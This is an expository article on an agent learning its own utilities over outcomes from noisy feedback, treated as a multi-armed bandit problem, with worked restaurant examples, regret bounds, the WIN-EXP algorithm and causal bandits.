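# Learning preferences over outcomes by trial and error from noisy feedback

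## What the agent knows and what it must find out

The agent knows what each of its actions brings about, or at least how likely each result is, but it does not yet know how much it values those results and can find out only by trying them. Decision theory usually assumes the reverse, that the agent knows what it wants but is unsure what its actions will do. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of how good a result was, and uses up an occasion on which the agent could have chosen something it already knew to be decent. The agent must decide how to use these occasions. This problem is mathematically close to the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options of unknown average reward in which the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose.

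### The terms

An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in a round, and an *outcome* is the result of an action. The *utility* of an outcome o, written u(o), is a number measuring how much the agent values it. Utilities are fixed from the start, but the agent does not know them. The agent does know the *outcome model*, written P(o|a), which gives the probability of each outcome o under each action a. An action that leads to several outcomes with known probabilities is a *lottery*.

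Utilities and the outcome model together give the expected utility of an action:

U(a) = Σ P(o|a) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

This is the ordinary expected-utility formula, and *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) writes it in the same way. Unusually, the agent here knows the probabilities of the outcomes but not their utilities.

After a round the agent receives *feedback*, which equals the true utility of the outcome it got plus *noise*, a random error that averages to zero and has standard deviation σ. For example, a meal tastes better to a hungry person, and someone in a hurry gives a careless rating. An error that is always in the same direction is a *bias*, and repetition does not remove it.

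The *horizon*, T, is the number of rounds the agent will play. Economists often replace it with a discount factor β, which makes each round count for slightly less than the one before; Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, take 1/(1−β) as the horizon in that case, so that a factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 rounds. The *gap* of an action, Δ(a), is the difference in expected utility between the best action and that one. *Regret* is the expected utility the agent loses over all T rounds compared with always taking the best action. If a* is the best action and a₁, a₂, …, a_T are the actions the agent takes,

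R(T) = T · U(a*) − E[U(a₁) + U(a₂) + … + U(a_T)].

The same quantity has a second form that is often handier. Let N(a) be the number of times the agent takes action a. Then

R(T) = Σ Δ(a) · E[N(a)], summed over all actions a.

Regret is the average reward lost through each kind of mistake times the expected number of times the agent makes it, summed over all kinds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives both forms for the standard bandit, but at first omits the expectation, which makes regret a random quantity. It counts the average reward of each chosen option rather than the noisy reward the agent saw, because otherwise an agent with a run of lucky readings could appear to have done better than the best possible policy.

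The agent cannot calculate its own regret, because doing so requires the utilities it is trying to learn. Someone who knows those utilities can use regret to compare learning methods.

### A newcomer's lunches

For example, a newcomer to a town eats lunch at the same place every day. She values curry at 0.8, soup at 0.6 and salad at 0.3. These values are fixed, but she does not know them.

In the *direct* version she can order each dish by name and get it. The best action is to order curry, and the gaps are 0 for curry, 0.2 for soup and 0.5 for salad. Suppose that over 100 lunches she orders curry 70 times, soup 20 times and salad 10 times. Her regret is 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 9, which is the utility of just over eleven plates of curry. Picking a dish at random every day would give her a regret of about 23.

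In the *lottery* version the kitchen decides what arrives. There are six possible orders, and she knows the probabilities attached to each.

| Order | Curry | Soup | Salad | Expected utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| a3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| a4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| a5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
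| a6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The best order is a3, which brings curry four times in five, and no order guarantees curry. A cautious newcomer who settles on a1 gets a soup she likes well enough, but she loses 0.10 per lunch compared with a3 and never learns anything about curry.

The noise in her feedback is either high (σ = 0.5) or low (σ = 0.1). The difference matters a good deal when the gaps are this small. If she tries curry and soup once each, and the errors follow a bell curve, the soup will look better than the curry about 39% of the time with high noise and about 8% of the time with low noise.

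She also has to find out more in the lottery version. If she can order dishes by name, she only needs to know that curry comes first. With the lotteries, she also needs to know how far apart the dishes' utilities are. If the utility of curry falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and the others stay the same, the ranking of the dishes doesn't change, but a3 is now worth 0.62 and a4 is worth 0.625, so a4 becomes the best order. Houlding correspondingly distinguishes a value function, which only ranks outcomes, from a utility function, which also represents strength of preference.

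A textbook method for measuring such strengths is to give the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0, then ask the person at what probability p she would be indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The newcomer's correct answer for soup would be 0.6, since a 60% chance of curry with a 40% chance of salad is worth 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, the same as soup. But the newcomer can't answer the question yet, having never eaten there.

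### Known effects with unknown values, and the reverse

The reverse problem is much better known. Suppose the newcomer knows how much she likes each dish but cannot read the menu, so u is known and P is not. She only needs to see which dish arrives and keep a tally for each order, without judging how good her lunch was.

Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards, takes this form. One algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse receives the reward function as an input and estimates the probability that an action leads to a given state as the share of past attempts in which it did. They contrast this with the bandit, where there are no such effects to estimate and all the uncertainty comes from noisy rewards. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the reward function is known in most applications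 and that the unknown effects of actions account for most of the difficulty. This is a fair description of games that come with a score. It fits less well where the reward is somebody's opinion, because designers then have to infer the reward function from people's answers.

Learning the probabilities P and learning the utilities u are tasks of different sizes, although the formula for expected utility just multiplies one by the other. In the lottery version, the newcomer has to learn three numbers, the utility of each dish. If she knew her tastes but not the menu, she would have to learn twelve, two probabilities for each of six orders, since the third probability follows from the other two. There can be fewer numbers to learn if actions share causes. In Fudenberg and He's model, where the agent knows all the payoffs and has to learn the probabilities, a commuter who takes one route also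 learns about every other route that uses the same roads.

Which of the two problems an agent faces depends on what one counts as an outcome, so it is not always obvious. Fudenberg and He fit the ordinary bandit into their own framework by giving each arm a known list of possible payoffs with unknown probabilities. The newcomer's problem can be described the same way. If the outcome is "a lunch she rates four out of five", she knows what a four is worth to her but not how often she will give curry a four. This description is valid, but it discards the menu, and with it the fact that a2 and a6 can both bring the same salad, so that tasting the salad under one order is evidence about the other.

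### Adaptive utility

In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the idea of an agent that learns its own utilities, which they called *adaptive utility*. They had noticed that standard decision theory allows for new information to change a person's probabilities but not her utilities, as they later wrote in *Adaptive Utility* (1987).

Their remedy was to let experience revise the utilities a person expects. Before an event she has an expectation of how much she will enjoy it. Afterwards she compares that expectation with what she got, and any discrepancy shifts the expectation for next time. The shift follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. If both her uncertainty and the noise follow bell curves, the rule takes a simple form:

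new estimate = old estimate + w · (feedback − old estimate), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of her uncertainty before the meal. Say the newcomer expects curry to be worth 0.5, with τ = 0.2, and her first plate yields a signal of 0.9. With low noise w is 0.8 and her estimate jumps to 0.82. With high noise w is about 0.14 and the estimate only creeps up to about 0.56. The same pleasant lunch should persuade her of much less if she knows that her reactions to single lunches are unreliable.

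Learning changes the agent's estimate of the utility of curry, but the utility itself stays at 0.8 throughout. This separates adaptive utility from theories in which tastes themselves change, through age, habit or fashion, though the two are easy to confuse when only behaviour is visible. Houlding thinks Cyert and DeGroot did not always distinguish them. They had used adaptive utility to explain fads, which he thinks more plausibly come from real changes in taste. He also rejects their use of it to explain the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no single utility function. People in that experiment experience no outcomes between the two choices, so unless merely hearing the offer teaches them something about what they like, learning can't explain their answers. Both objections seem right, but they concern what the theory can explain about people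 and don't affect its advice to an uncertain agent.

Even without the paradox, there is reason to think people often do not know how much they will like something until they try it. Houlding points to test drives and free samples, which would have little purpose if buyers already knew how much they would like the product.

An agent that will choose only once should take the action with the highest expected utility under its present beliefs, exactly as if those beliefs were certain. If the newcomer expects 0.55 from soup and 0.50 from curry and is leaving town tonight, she should have the soup. If she has 100 lunches ahead of her, trying the curry lowers her expected utility at one lunch by 0.05, but if it turns out to be worth 0.8, she benefits at every later lunch. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such early trials as an investment in information.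 The more a consumer invests in the early periods, the sooner she knows her own utility function.

### Where the problem arises

Shoppers are the original case, and there is some evidence that they behave as the theory suggests. Houlding reviews a study by Erdem and Keane of liquid detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. In their model, a household is unsure of a brand's qualities, and each use gives it a noisy signal. For example, it may take many washes to find out whether a detergent protects colours. A version in which households also consider what they will learn from a purchase described the data slightly better than one in which they consider only the next purchase, so the data only weakly favour deliberate exploration.

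Software that assists people may have to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning them herself. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning which options are rewarding. The robot sees which options she picks but not the rewards she receives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose viewer samples genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most, so the service would be wrong to treat her early choices as settled preferences.

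Bidders in online advertising auctions are another case. In *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value* (Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis, 2017), bidders see what an advertisement was worth only when they win it. *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the true worth is the difference between winning and losing, which nobody observes directly.

*IncVNM* (2026) describes a recommender system for products with random outcomes, a problem closely related to the lottery version. The system learns a user's utility function from clicks. It did better than a system that learned only a ranking of products, though the test had no noise, as the user's clicks were fully consistent with a true utility function. The newcomer's lotteries would lead us to expect this advantage, because valuing a new gamble requires knowing how strongly the user prefers one outcome to another,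 and a ranking of past favourites doesn't include that information.

The largest systems of this kind are language models trained on human judgements. A model's response is its own outcome, so this is the direct version of the problem with a very large number of options. The developers don't know the utility of each response to the people who read it. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) fitted a reward model, a learned estimate of u, to choices between pairs of responses, and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to ask about next. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. Another large model simulated the human choices, so the reduction with real people could be smaller or larger.

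Learning from many raters is more complicated than learning from one because their preferences can differ. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a user study in which participants rated a robot's behaviour on two tasks, and their ratings varied substantially between people. A learner that pools such ratings treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's preferences.

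## Turning outcomes into the arms of a bandit

An agent that is learning its own utilities can use existing methods for multi-armed bandits if it can restate its problem as a bandit problem. Restating a problem as one that has already been solved is called a *reduction*.

In the standard bandit, an agent picks one of K options, called *arms*, in each of T rounds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists three assumptions. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards, and every pull is an independent draw from it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Slivkins restricts the range only for simplicity, and similar results hold when the errors follow a bell curve, as the newcomer's do.

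### Actions with one certain outcome

If each action has one certain outcome, the reduction takes four steps.

1. Write down the outcome of each action.
2. Group the actions that have the same outcome.
3. Keep one action from each group (the cheapest, if the actions have known costs) and discard the rest.
4. Treat each outcome on the list as an arm. To pull the arm, take the action kept for it. The reward is the feedback minus the cost of that action.

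The list includes only outcomes that some action brings about. If the sign outside the restaurant shows a fish stew that the kitchen no longer makes, the newcomer doesn't need to find out whether she would like it.

For example, suppose she has five ways to get lunch. Curry costs her 0.10 at the counter, where the queue is long, and 0.05 from the waiter, who expects a tip. Soup costs 0.02 at the counter and 0.05 from the waiter. Salad from the self-service bar has no such cost. She keeps three arms, the waiter's curry, the counter's soup and the salad, which are worth 0.75, 0.58 and 0.30 after costs. The costs still matter when she compares the arms. If the tip were 0.25, the waiter's curry would be worth only 0.55 and the counter's curry 0.70, so she should queue.

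Subtracting the costs works only if they are in the same units as utility and the feedback doesn't already include them. If tipping puts her in a bad mood and she rates the curry lower for it, subtracting the tip counts it twice. Subtraction also fails if the costs come out of a budget that must last all T rounds, since an expensive lunch today may rule out another one next week. Slivkins treats such limits as a separate problem.

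Known costs are common in practice. In the auctions that Feng and colleagues study, the utility of winning is the bidder's value minus her payment. After each auction she learns what every possible bid would have cost her, so she only has to learn her value.

Merging matters because a bandit algorithm treats every arm as a complete unknown. Without merging, an agent would keep testing soup ordered from the waiter after it had learned all about the same soup ordered at the counter. In the worst case, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to √(KT), where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds, as Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) note in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*. If there were twelve ways to order the same three dishes, an agent that didn't merge them would have a regret guarantee about twice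 as large as necessary, because √(12/3) = 2.

### Why the reduction leaves regret unchanged

The proof must show that a bandit method does as well on the original problem as on the arms, and that the agent loses nothing by discarding actions.

Let o(a) be the outcome of action a and c(a) its cost, so that U(a) = u(o(a)) − c(a). For each reachable outcome o, let c(o) be the lowest cost of any action that produces it. The corresponding arm then has value v(o) = u(o) − c(o).

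The best arm is worth exactly as much as the best action, because every discarded action leads to the same outcome as one the agent kept, at the same or higher cost. Regret therefore has the same benchmark in both problems.

The agent can now follow any bandit method. When the method picks outcome o, the agent takes the action it kept for o and uses the feedback minus the cost as the reward. This reward averages v(o) and its distribution depends only on the arm, so the conditions the method was designed for hold. In each round, the agent's loss and the method's loss in the bandit are both the difference between the best arm's average reward and v(o), so the two regrets over T rounds are equal.

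It remains to check that no clever method could have made use of the discarded actions. Take any method that uses the full list, and run it with one change: whenever it picks a discarded action, the agent takes the cheapest action with the same outcome instead, but records the feedback under the original name. The feedback has the same distribution as before, so the method goes on to make the same choices with the same probabilities. The only effect is a saving in costs, equal to

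Σ [c(a) − c(o(a))] · E[N(a)], summed over all actions a.

This is never negative, and it is zero without costs. So the lowest regret the agent can achieve is the same with the arms as with the full list of actions.

### Every bandit is a case of this problem

We can also turn any bandit with K arms and average rewards μ₁, …, μ_K into a problem of learning preferences over outcomes. We define K outcomes, let action i lead to outcome i with certainty, and set u(oᵢ) = μᵢ. The reward from arm i becomes the feedback on outcome i, and its deviation from μᵢ becomes the noise, which averages to zero because μᵢ is the arm's average reward.

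One example in Slivkins is a doctor choosing among treatments for a series of patients. In the translated version, an outcome is "the patient receives drug 3", its utility is the drug's average effectiveness, and the differences between patients are the noise. The doctor knows for certain which action leads to which outcome, but this does not help them find the best drug.

If some method could guarantee less regret on every problem with known outcomes than is possible for bandits, the doctor could use it to beat the limit for bandits, which is a contradiction. Lower bounds on bandit regret therefore hold here as well. However, the noise in a bandit can differ from arm to arm. For example, a reward that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.5 when μ = 0.5 and 0.3 when μ = 0.9. So the construction covers every bandit only if the noise can depend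 on the outcome. With a single σ for all outcomes, it covers only bandits whose arms are all equally noisy, including the standard textbook case with bell-curve errors.

The argument shows that some problems with known outcomes are as hard as bandits, but many are easier. Eldowa and colleagues describe a family of examples that range from as hard as a bandit to trivial. There are as many actions as outcomes, and each action is paired with its own outcome. With probability ε the action produces that outcome, and otherwise it produces an outcome chosen uniformly at random. At ε = 1 this is an ordinary bandit. At ε = 0 all the actions are the same lottery, so the agent's regret is zero whatever it does.

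### Lotteries as arms

In the lottery version, the newcomer can't pull the arm "curry" because no order guarantees curry. The simplest reduction treats each of the six orders as an arm. The feedback after order a averages U(a), because the noise averages to zero whichever dish arrives. If the kitchen draws afresh each day, the ratings for an order are also independent draws from one distribution, so the orders satisfy the assumptions of the standard bandit. Regret doesn't change, since its definition already uses U(a).

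Before running anything, she can shorten the list. Orders with identical probabilities merge just as actions with the same outcome did. She can also drop any order whose probabilities are a weighted average of those of other orders. Order a2 brings curry or salad with equal chances. She could get exactly the same chances by choosing at random between a3 (with probability 0.625) and a6 (with probability 0.375):

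- curry: 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5
- salad: 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5

Whatever the dishes are worth to her, a2 is therefore worth 0.625 · U(a3) + 0.375 · U(a6), which can't exceed the value of the better of a3 and a6. She doesn't need a2 as an experiment either, because she can imitate it by choosing a3 with probability 0.625 and a6 with probability 0.375. She can drop a5 for the same reasons, since it is a mixture of a3, a1 and a6 with weights 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. Each of the four remaining orders would be the best for some set of tastes. If the orders have costs, she can drop a mixture only if it costs at least as much as the same weighted average of the other orders' costs.

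This reduction is always available. In *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback*, Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that chooses among complete policies, such as different controllers for a robot. The outcome is the whole sequence of situations and moves that follows. They point out that the agent can apply a standard bandit algorithm to the policies using only the total reward, but would then ignore the much richer signal in the sequence.

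The newcomer's menu shows how much there is to ignore. Say she has tried a1, a2 and a6 often enough to know that they are worth 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. Since a1 is always soup and a6 is always salad, soup is worth 0.60 and salad 0.30. Since a2 is half curry and half salad, curry must be worth 2 × 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.80. It follows that a3 is worth 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70, which makes it the best order on the menu, and she has never ordered it. A bandit algorithm that treats the orders as unrelated arms would still have no estimate for a3 at all. (She would have reached the answer with a2 dropped as well, but only by trying a3 or a4.)

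The algorithm also ignores which dish arrived, so a salad under a3 doesn't improve its estimate for a6. Slivkins gives a similar example of a shop that tries out prices. A customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one, so a single sale gives information about several arms.

The waste is greatest when there are many actions and few outcomes. In some of the auctions that Feng and colleagues study, there can be many possible bids but only two outcomes, a click or no click. Treating each of B bids as an arm gives regret that grows like √(B · T), while their algorithm, which uses the outcomes, gives √(2 · T · log B). With 100 bids, ignoring constant factors, these are 10√T and about 3√T.

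When there are few actions and many outcomes, the simple reduction is reasonable. An agent choosing between two restaurants with fifty dishes each can compare the restaurants without working out what every dish is worth. Eldowa and colleagues discuss a measure of the effective number of options that reflects this. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. This sum never exceeds the number of actions or the number of outcomes. For the newcomer's menu it is 0.8 + 1 + 1 = 2.8, and even with a hundred orders for the same three dishes it could not exceed 3.

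### When the agent does not see the outcome

So far the newcomer has known which dish she was eating. This is *outcome feedback*, or mediator feedback in the terminology of Metelli and colleagues: the agent sees the outcome and gets a noisy signal of its utility. Now imagine that she writes down her order and her rating each day but not the dish, and a month later has only the notebook to go on. What she has is *linear feedback*, a noisy signal of the expected utility of each order. (Expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities, hence the name.)

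The ratings for an order still average U(a), but they vary more, because the luck of the draw is now mixed in with the noise. The law of total variance gives the size of the effect. The variance of the ratings is the average variance for a given dish, plus the variance of the dishes' own utilities:

Var(feedback | a) = σ² + Σ P(o|a) · (u(o) − U(a))², summed over all outcomes o.

Order a2 is worth 0.55 on average. Curry is 0.25 above this and salad is 0.25 below, so the lottery contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. With high noise the feedback contributes 0.5² = 0.25, and the total is 0.3125, a standard deviation of about 0.56. The same calculation for the whole menu gives:

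| Order | Variance from the lottery | Total, high noise | Total, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0100 |
| a2 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.0725 |
| a3 | 0.0400 | 0.2900 | 0.0500 |
| a4 | 0.0075 | 0.2575 | 0.0175 |
| a5 | 0.0424 | 0.2924 | 0.0524 |
| a6 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0100 |

The number of trials needed to estimate an average to a given precision is proportional to the variance. If a person doesn't note which dish she ate, a2 needs only 25% more trials than a plain soup or salad when noise is high. When noise is low, a2 needs more than seven times as many, and a3 needs five times as many. A person with reliable reactions therefore gains much more from noting what she ate than a person with erratic ratings.

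The extra variance also differs from order to order. If an algorithm never observes the dishes and assumes σ = 0.1 for every order, it will be far too confident about a2 and a3.

### Two readings of noise

We can interpret the noise in the newcomer's ratings in two ways. The curry may give her a fixed utility of 0.8 every time, and her ratings are imprecise signals of it, as with the careless rater. Or her enjoyment may vary from one lunch to the next, with an average of 0.8, which better describes the hungry diner.

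Expected regret is the same whether the signal is imprecise or her enjoyment varies. Let e_t be the error in round t and o_t the dish she gets. She sees u(o_t) + e_t in both cases, so any given method makes the same choices. She receives u(o_t) if the signal is imprecise and u(o_t) + e_t if her enjoyment varies, so the totals over T rounds differ by e₁ + … + e_T. Each error averages to zero whatever she ordered, because she ordered before it occurred, so the expected total is the same.

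Variation in an agent's enjoyment doesn't give her an advantage, even though she returns to dishes that gave her lucky readings. A lucky reading affects only which dish she orders next, and the error at that lunch is a fresh draw. Her running average for a favourite dish may well be too high, but that doesn't make her enjoy the dish more the next time she orders it.

The two readings differ in how much her total can vary. If she orders curry by name for 100 lunches and only the signal is imprecise, her total is exactly 80. If her enjoyment itself varies with σ = 0.5, her total is 80 on average, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 = 5. This matters to someone who cares about avoiding a bad run as well as about the average.

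They also differ if she can tell in advance what kind of day it is. Suppose she enjoys curry more when she is hungry. Then she can do better than always ordering the same dish by checking how hungry she is before she orders. Slivkins calls such information a *context*, and an agent that has it should learn which dish is best in each context. If only her ratings vary, the same dish is best every day, though knowing how hungry she was could still help her correct the ratings.

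### What the reduction needs

The reduction rests on four conditions.

- Utilities are fixed. Otherwise old feedback describes tastes that the agent no longer has.
- Nothing carries over from one trial to the next. Otherwise the value of an outcome depends on what came before it, as with a third curry in three days, and an arm has no single average.
- The outcome model is correct. Otherwise the agent may merge actions that differ, or discard the best one.
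- Feedback is unbiased. Otherwise the agent settles on the outcome that gets the best feedback, which may not be the one it values most. A constant error that is the same for every outcome does no harm, because it leaves all the gaps as they were.

Economists make similar assumptions. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2017) models a shopper who knows the objective features of every good but has to learn her own tastes by consuming. Its axioms include that her preferences are stable and that she remembers what she has learned. A bandit algorithm also needs memory, but many methods store only a count and an average for each arm. Another axiom is that experience with one good teaches her nothing about any other. The reduction doesn't need this to be true. If liking one soup is evidence that she will like another, an algorithm that keeps the arms separate still works, but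 learns more slowly than it could.

Some bandit models don't assume fixed utilities. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews models in which payoffs can change arbitrarily, as if an opponent were choosing them, and the benchmark is the single option that would have done best over the whole run. In one example, an agent sees the payoffs of both options, including the one it didn't choose, and always picks the option with the best record so far. It earns nothing, while either option alone would have given a payoff about half the time. Any method that doesn't randomise can fail this way, so dropping the assumption of fixed utilities requires different algorithms as well as a different benchmark.

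The third condition depends on how much the agent uses the outcome model. An agent that treats all six orders as separate arms never uses the menu's probabilities, so they don't need to be right, as long as the kitchen's actual probabilities stay fixed. An agent that drops a2 and a5 is relying on the menu to be right. If a2 actually brought curry every time, it would be the best order available, and the agent would have ruled it out without trying it. Using the model can still help when it is only roughly right. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, their outcome-based algorithm still did better than the plain bandit approach when the probabilities and payments it received contained errors.

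## Using known probabilities to learn about many actions at once

An agent that knows the outcome model does not have to estimate the value of each action separately. It can estimate the utility of each outcome and then calculate the value of every action:

Û(a) = Σ P(o|a) · û(o), summed over all outcomes o,

where û(o) is the average feedback the agent has received on outcome o. A single observed outcome therefore changes the estimate for every action that can produce it. If a good plate of curry raises the newcomer's estimate for curry by δ, her estimate for a3 rises by 0.8δ, for a2 by 0.5δ, for a4 by 0.25δ and for a5 by 0.2δ. Her estimates for a1 and a6 stay the same, because those orders never bring curry.

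### How precise the estimates are

Let n(o) be the number of times the agent has received outcome o. The variance of the estimated difference between two actions a and b is

σ² · Σ (P(o|a) − P(o|b))² / n(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose the newcomer has tasted each dish 30 times and her noise is high (σ = 0.5). Order a3's probability of bringing curry is 0.55 higher than a4's, its probability of bringing soup is 0.75 lower, and its probability of bringing salad is 0.20 higher. The squared differences sum to 0.905, so the standard error of her estimate of the gap in value between the two orders is 0.5 × √(0.905/30), or about 0.087. Order a3 is better by only 0.05, so she would still wrongly rank a4 above it about 28% of the time. With low noise (σ = 0.1), the standard error is 0.017 and she would almost never get the order wrong.

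She can collect these tastings in about 90 lunches without ordering a4. She needs 30 orders of a1, 37 or 38 of a3, and a6 for the rest. If she instead spent all 90 lunches on a3 and a4, ignored the dishes, and compared the two orders only through their own ratings, the standard error would be about 0.11, and she would learn nothing about the other orders.

The formula also shows that actions with similar probabilities are easy to compare, because the part of their probabilities that they share cancels out. A seventh order that brings curry 70% of the time and salad 30% of the time would be worth 0.65, the same as a4. But after the same 30 tastings of each dish, the standard error of its difference from a3 would be 0.013, about a seventh of the standard error of a4's difference from a3.

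### Scoring every action after each round

Running averages work when utilities are fixed. Feng and colleagues designed the WIN-EXP algorithm for bidders whose value may change arbitrarily from one auction to the next. It keeps a probability π(a) for each action and adjusts all the probabilities after every round. With N actions and |O| outcomes, it works as follows.

1. Start with π(a) = 1/N for every action.
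2. Draw an action according to π, take it, and note the outcome o and the feedback r.
3. Give every action a the score (r − 1) · P(o|a) / P(o), where P(o) = Σ π(b) · P(o|b), summed over all actions b, is the overall chance of that outcome before the draw.
4. Multiply each π(a) by exp(η · score), rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The step size η is √(log N / (2T|O|)), with natural logarithms. The agent doesn't need to know the outcome probabilities until after it has acted, so the method also works if the menu changes daily and the newcomer sees it only after her meal.

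The table gives the scores after her first lunch for each dish that might arrive, if she rates that dish at its true utility. The last column is the average over the three dishes, weighted by their chances of arriving.

| Order | Curry arrives | Soup arrives | Salad arrives | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | −1.23 | 0 | −0.40 |
| a2 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.45 |
| a3 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.30 |
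| a4 | −0.17 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.35 |
| a5 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −1.10 | −0.54 |
| a6 | 0 | 0 | −1.83 | −0.70 |

Even a plate of curry lowers the probability of a3, because no score is ever positive. Each dish counts against the orders that could have brought it, but a good dish counts against them less, so over many lunches a3 still ends up ahead of the other orders. Dividing by P(o) corrects for some dishes arriving more often than others, and makes the average score of an order equal to U(a) − 1 whatever the current probabilities are.

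The regret depends on how much the scores vary. With rewards between −1 and 1, the expected square of an action's score is at most 4 · Σ P(o|a)/P(o), summed over outcomes. Now average this over the actions, weighting each by π(a). Since Σ π(a) · P(o|a) is just P(o), every outcome contributes exactly 1 to the sum and the total is 4|O|. An algorithm that learns only about the action it took has to divide by π(a) instead, and the same calculation gives a multiple of N. The regret of WIN-EXP is then at most

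2ηT|O| + (log N)/η = 2√(2 · T · |O| · log N),

whereas the bound for a plain bandit algorithm is of order √(TN).

For the newcomer's menu the difference is negligible, because |O| · log N is 5.4 and N is 6. It becomes large only when actions far outnumber outcomes, as in the earlier example with a hundred bids. The constant also matters, because with six orders the bound is about 6.6√T, which drops below the regret of ordering at random only after about 1,750 lunches. The bound allows for arbitrary changes in taste, so it is very cautious for someone whose tastes are fixed.

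No method can have a much better worst-case guarantee. This problem is closely related to *bandits with expert advice*, where each expert recommends a probability for each option. The experts correspond to actions and the options to outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024) proved in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* that, when there are more experts than options and feedback takes a restricted form, no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(|O| · T · log(N/|O|)).

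Having many outcomes is less of a problem if observing one reveals the value of others. For example, in an auction for bundles of items, winning one bundle may reveal what others are worth. Feng and colleagues extend WIN-EXP to this case. Up to logarithmic factors, the new bound uses the size of the largest set of outcomes in which none reveals the value of another, instead of |O|.

They tested the algorithm on simulated search advertising auctions with 20 bidders and three advertising slots, running each experiment 30 times. WIN-EXP had lower regret than EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, whether the rival bidders bid at random or were also learning. As they allowed finer bids, EXP3's regret rose while WIN-EXP's barely changed, as expected from the bounds.

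In the test with erroneous probabilities, WIN-EXP kept its advantage even when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is large for a probability, and its lead was clear with smaller errors. In another test, the learner saw only the click probability and price for its own bid and estimated the rest by regression, but it still beat EXP3. These results are encouraging for an agent with a rough outcome model. They are weaker evidence about a model that is always wrong in the same direction, because the errors added in the first test averaged to zero.

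### Causal bandits

The newcomer's tastes are fixed, so she can use averages again. The closest match to her problem is a *causal bandit*, in which an action sets some variables, these influence others, and a few of the variables affect the reward directly. In *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge*, Lu, Meisami and colleagues (2019) assume that the agent knows how likely each combination of values of these direct causes is under each action, and sees which combination occurred. Each combination is then an outcome, and its average reward is its utility.

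Their algorithm C-UCB adapts the bandit method UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each option by an optimistic estimate of its value. C-UCB makes these estimates for outcomes, adding a bonus of √(4 · log T / n(o)) to the average feedback on outcome o when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. It then weights the estimates by P(o|a) to get an optimistic value for each action, and chooses the action with the highest value.

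Suppose the newcomer plans 100 lunches and has had curry 4 times, soup 25 times and salad 16 times, and her averages happen to be right. Scaled to σ = 0.5, the bonuses are 1.07 for curry, 0.43 for soup and 0.54 for salad. The optimistic values are 1.66 for order a3, 1.36 for a2 and 1.24 for a4. She orders a3, partly because curry is good and partly because she has had so little of it.

A second algorithm, C-TS, samples a utility for each outcome from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if those utilities were correct. Both algorithms have regret of order √(|O| · T), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of actions. For C-TS, this regret is an average over the possible utilities. Lu and colleagues also construct a problem in which only one of many variables matters and the regret of ordinary UCB grows roughly with the square root of the number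 of actions.

One of their simulations had 256 possible actions but only 16 outcomes, so the bounds differ by a factor of √(256/16) = 4. Within a few hundred rounds, the causal algorithms had about a third as much regret as the ordinary ones. When Lu and colleagues increased the number of actions from 81 to 2,401 and kept the outcomes the same, only the ordinary algorithms' regret kept rising.

Another simulation, based on Adobe's email campaigns, resembles the newcomer's restaurant. A marketer chooses a product, a purpose and a time of day, and the company picks an email at random from the matching pool. Clicks depend directly on the length of the subject line, the template and the time of day. There are 80 actions and 12 outcomes, and the causal algorithms again did clearly better. In both simulations, these algorithms had exactly the right probabilities.

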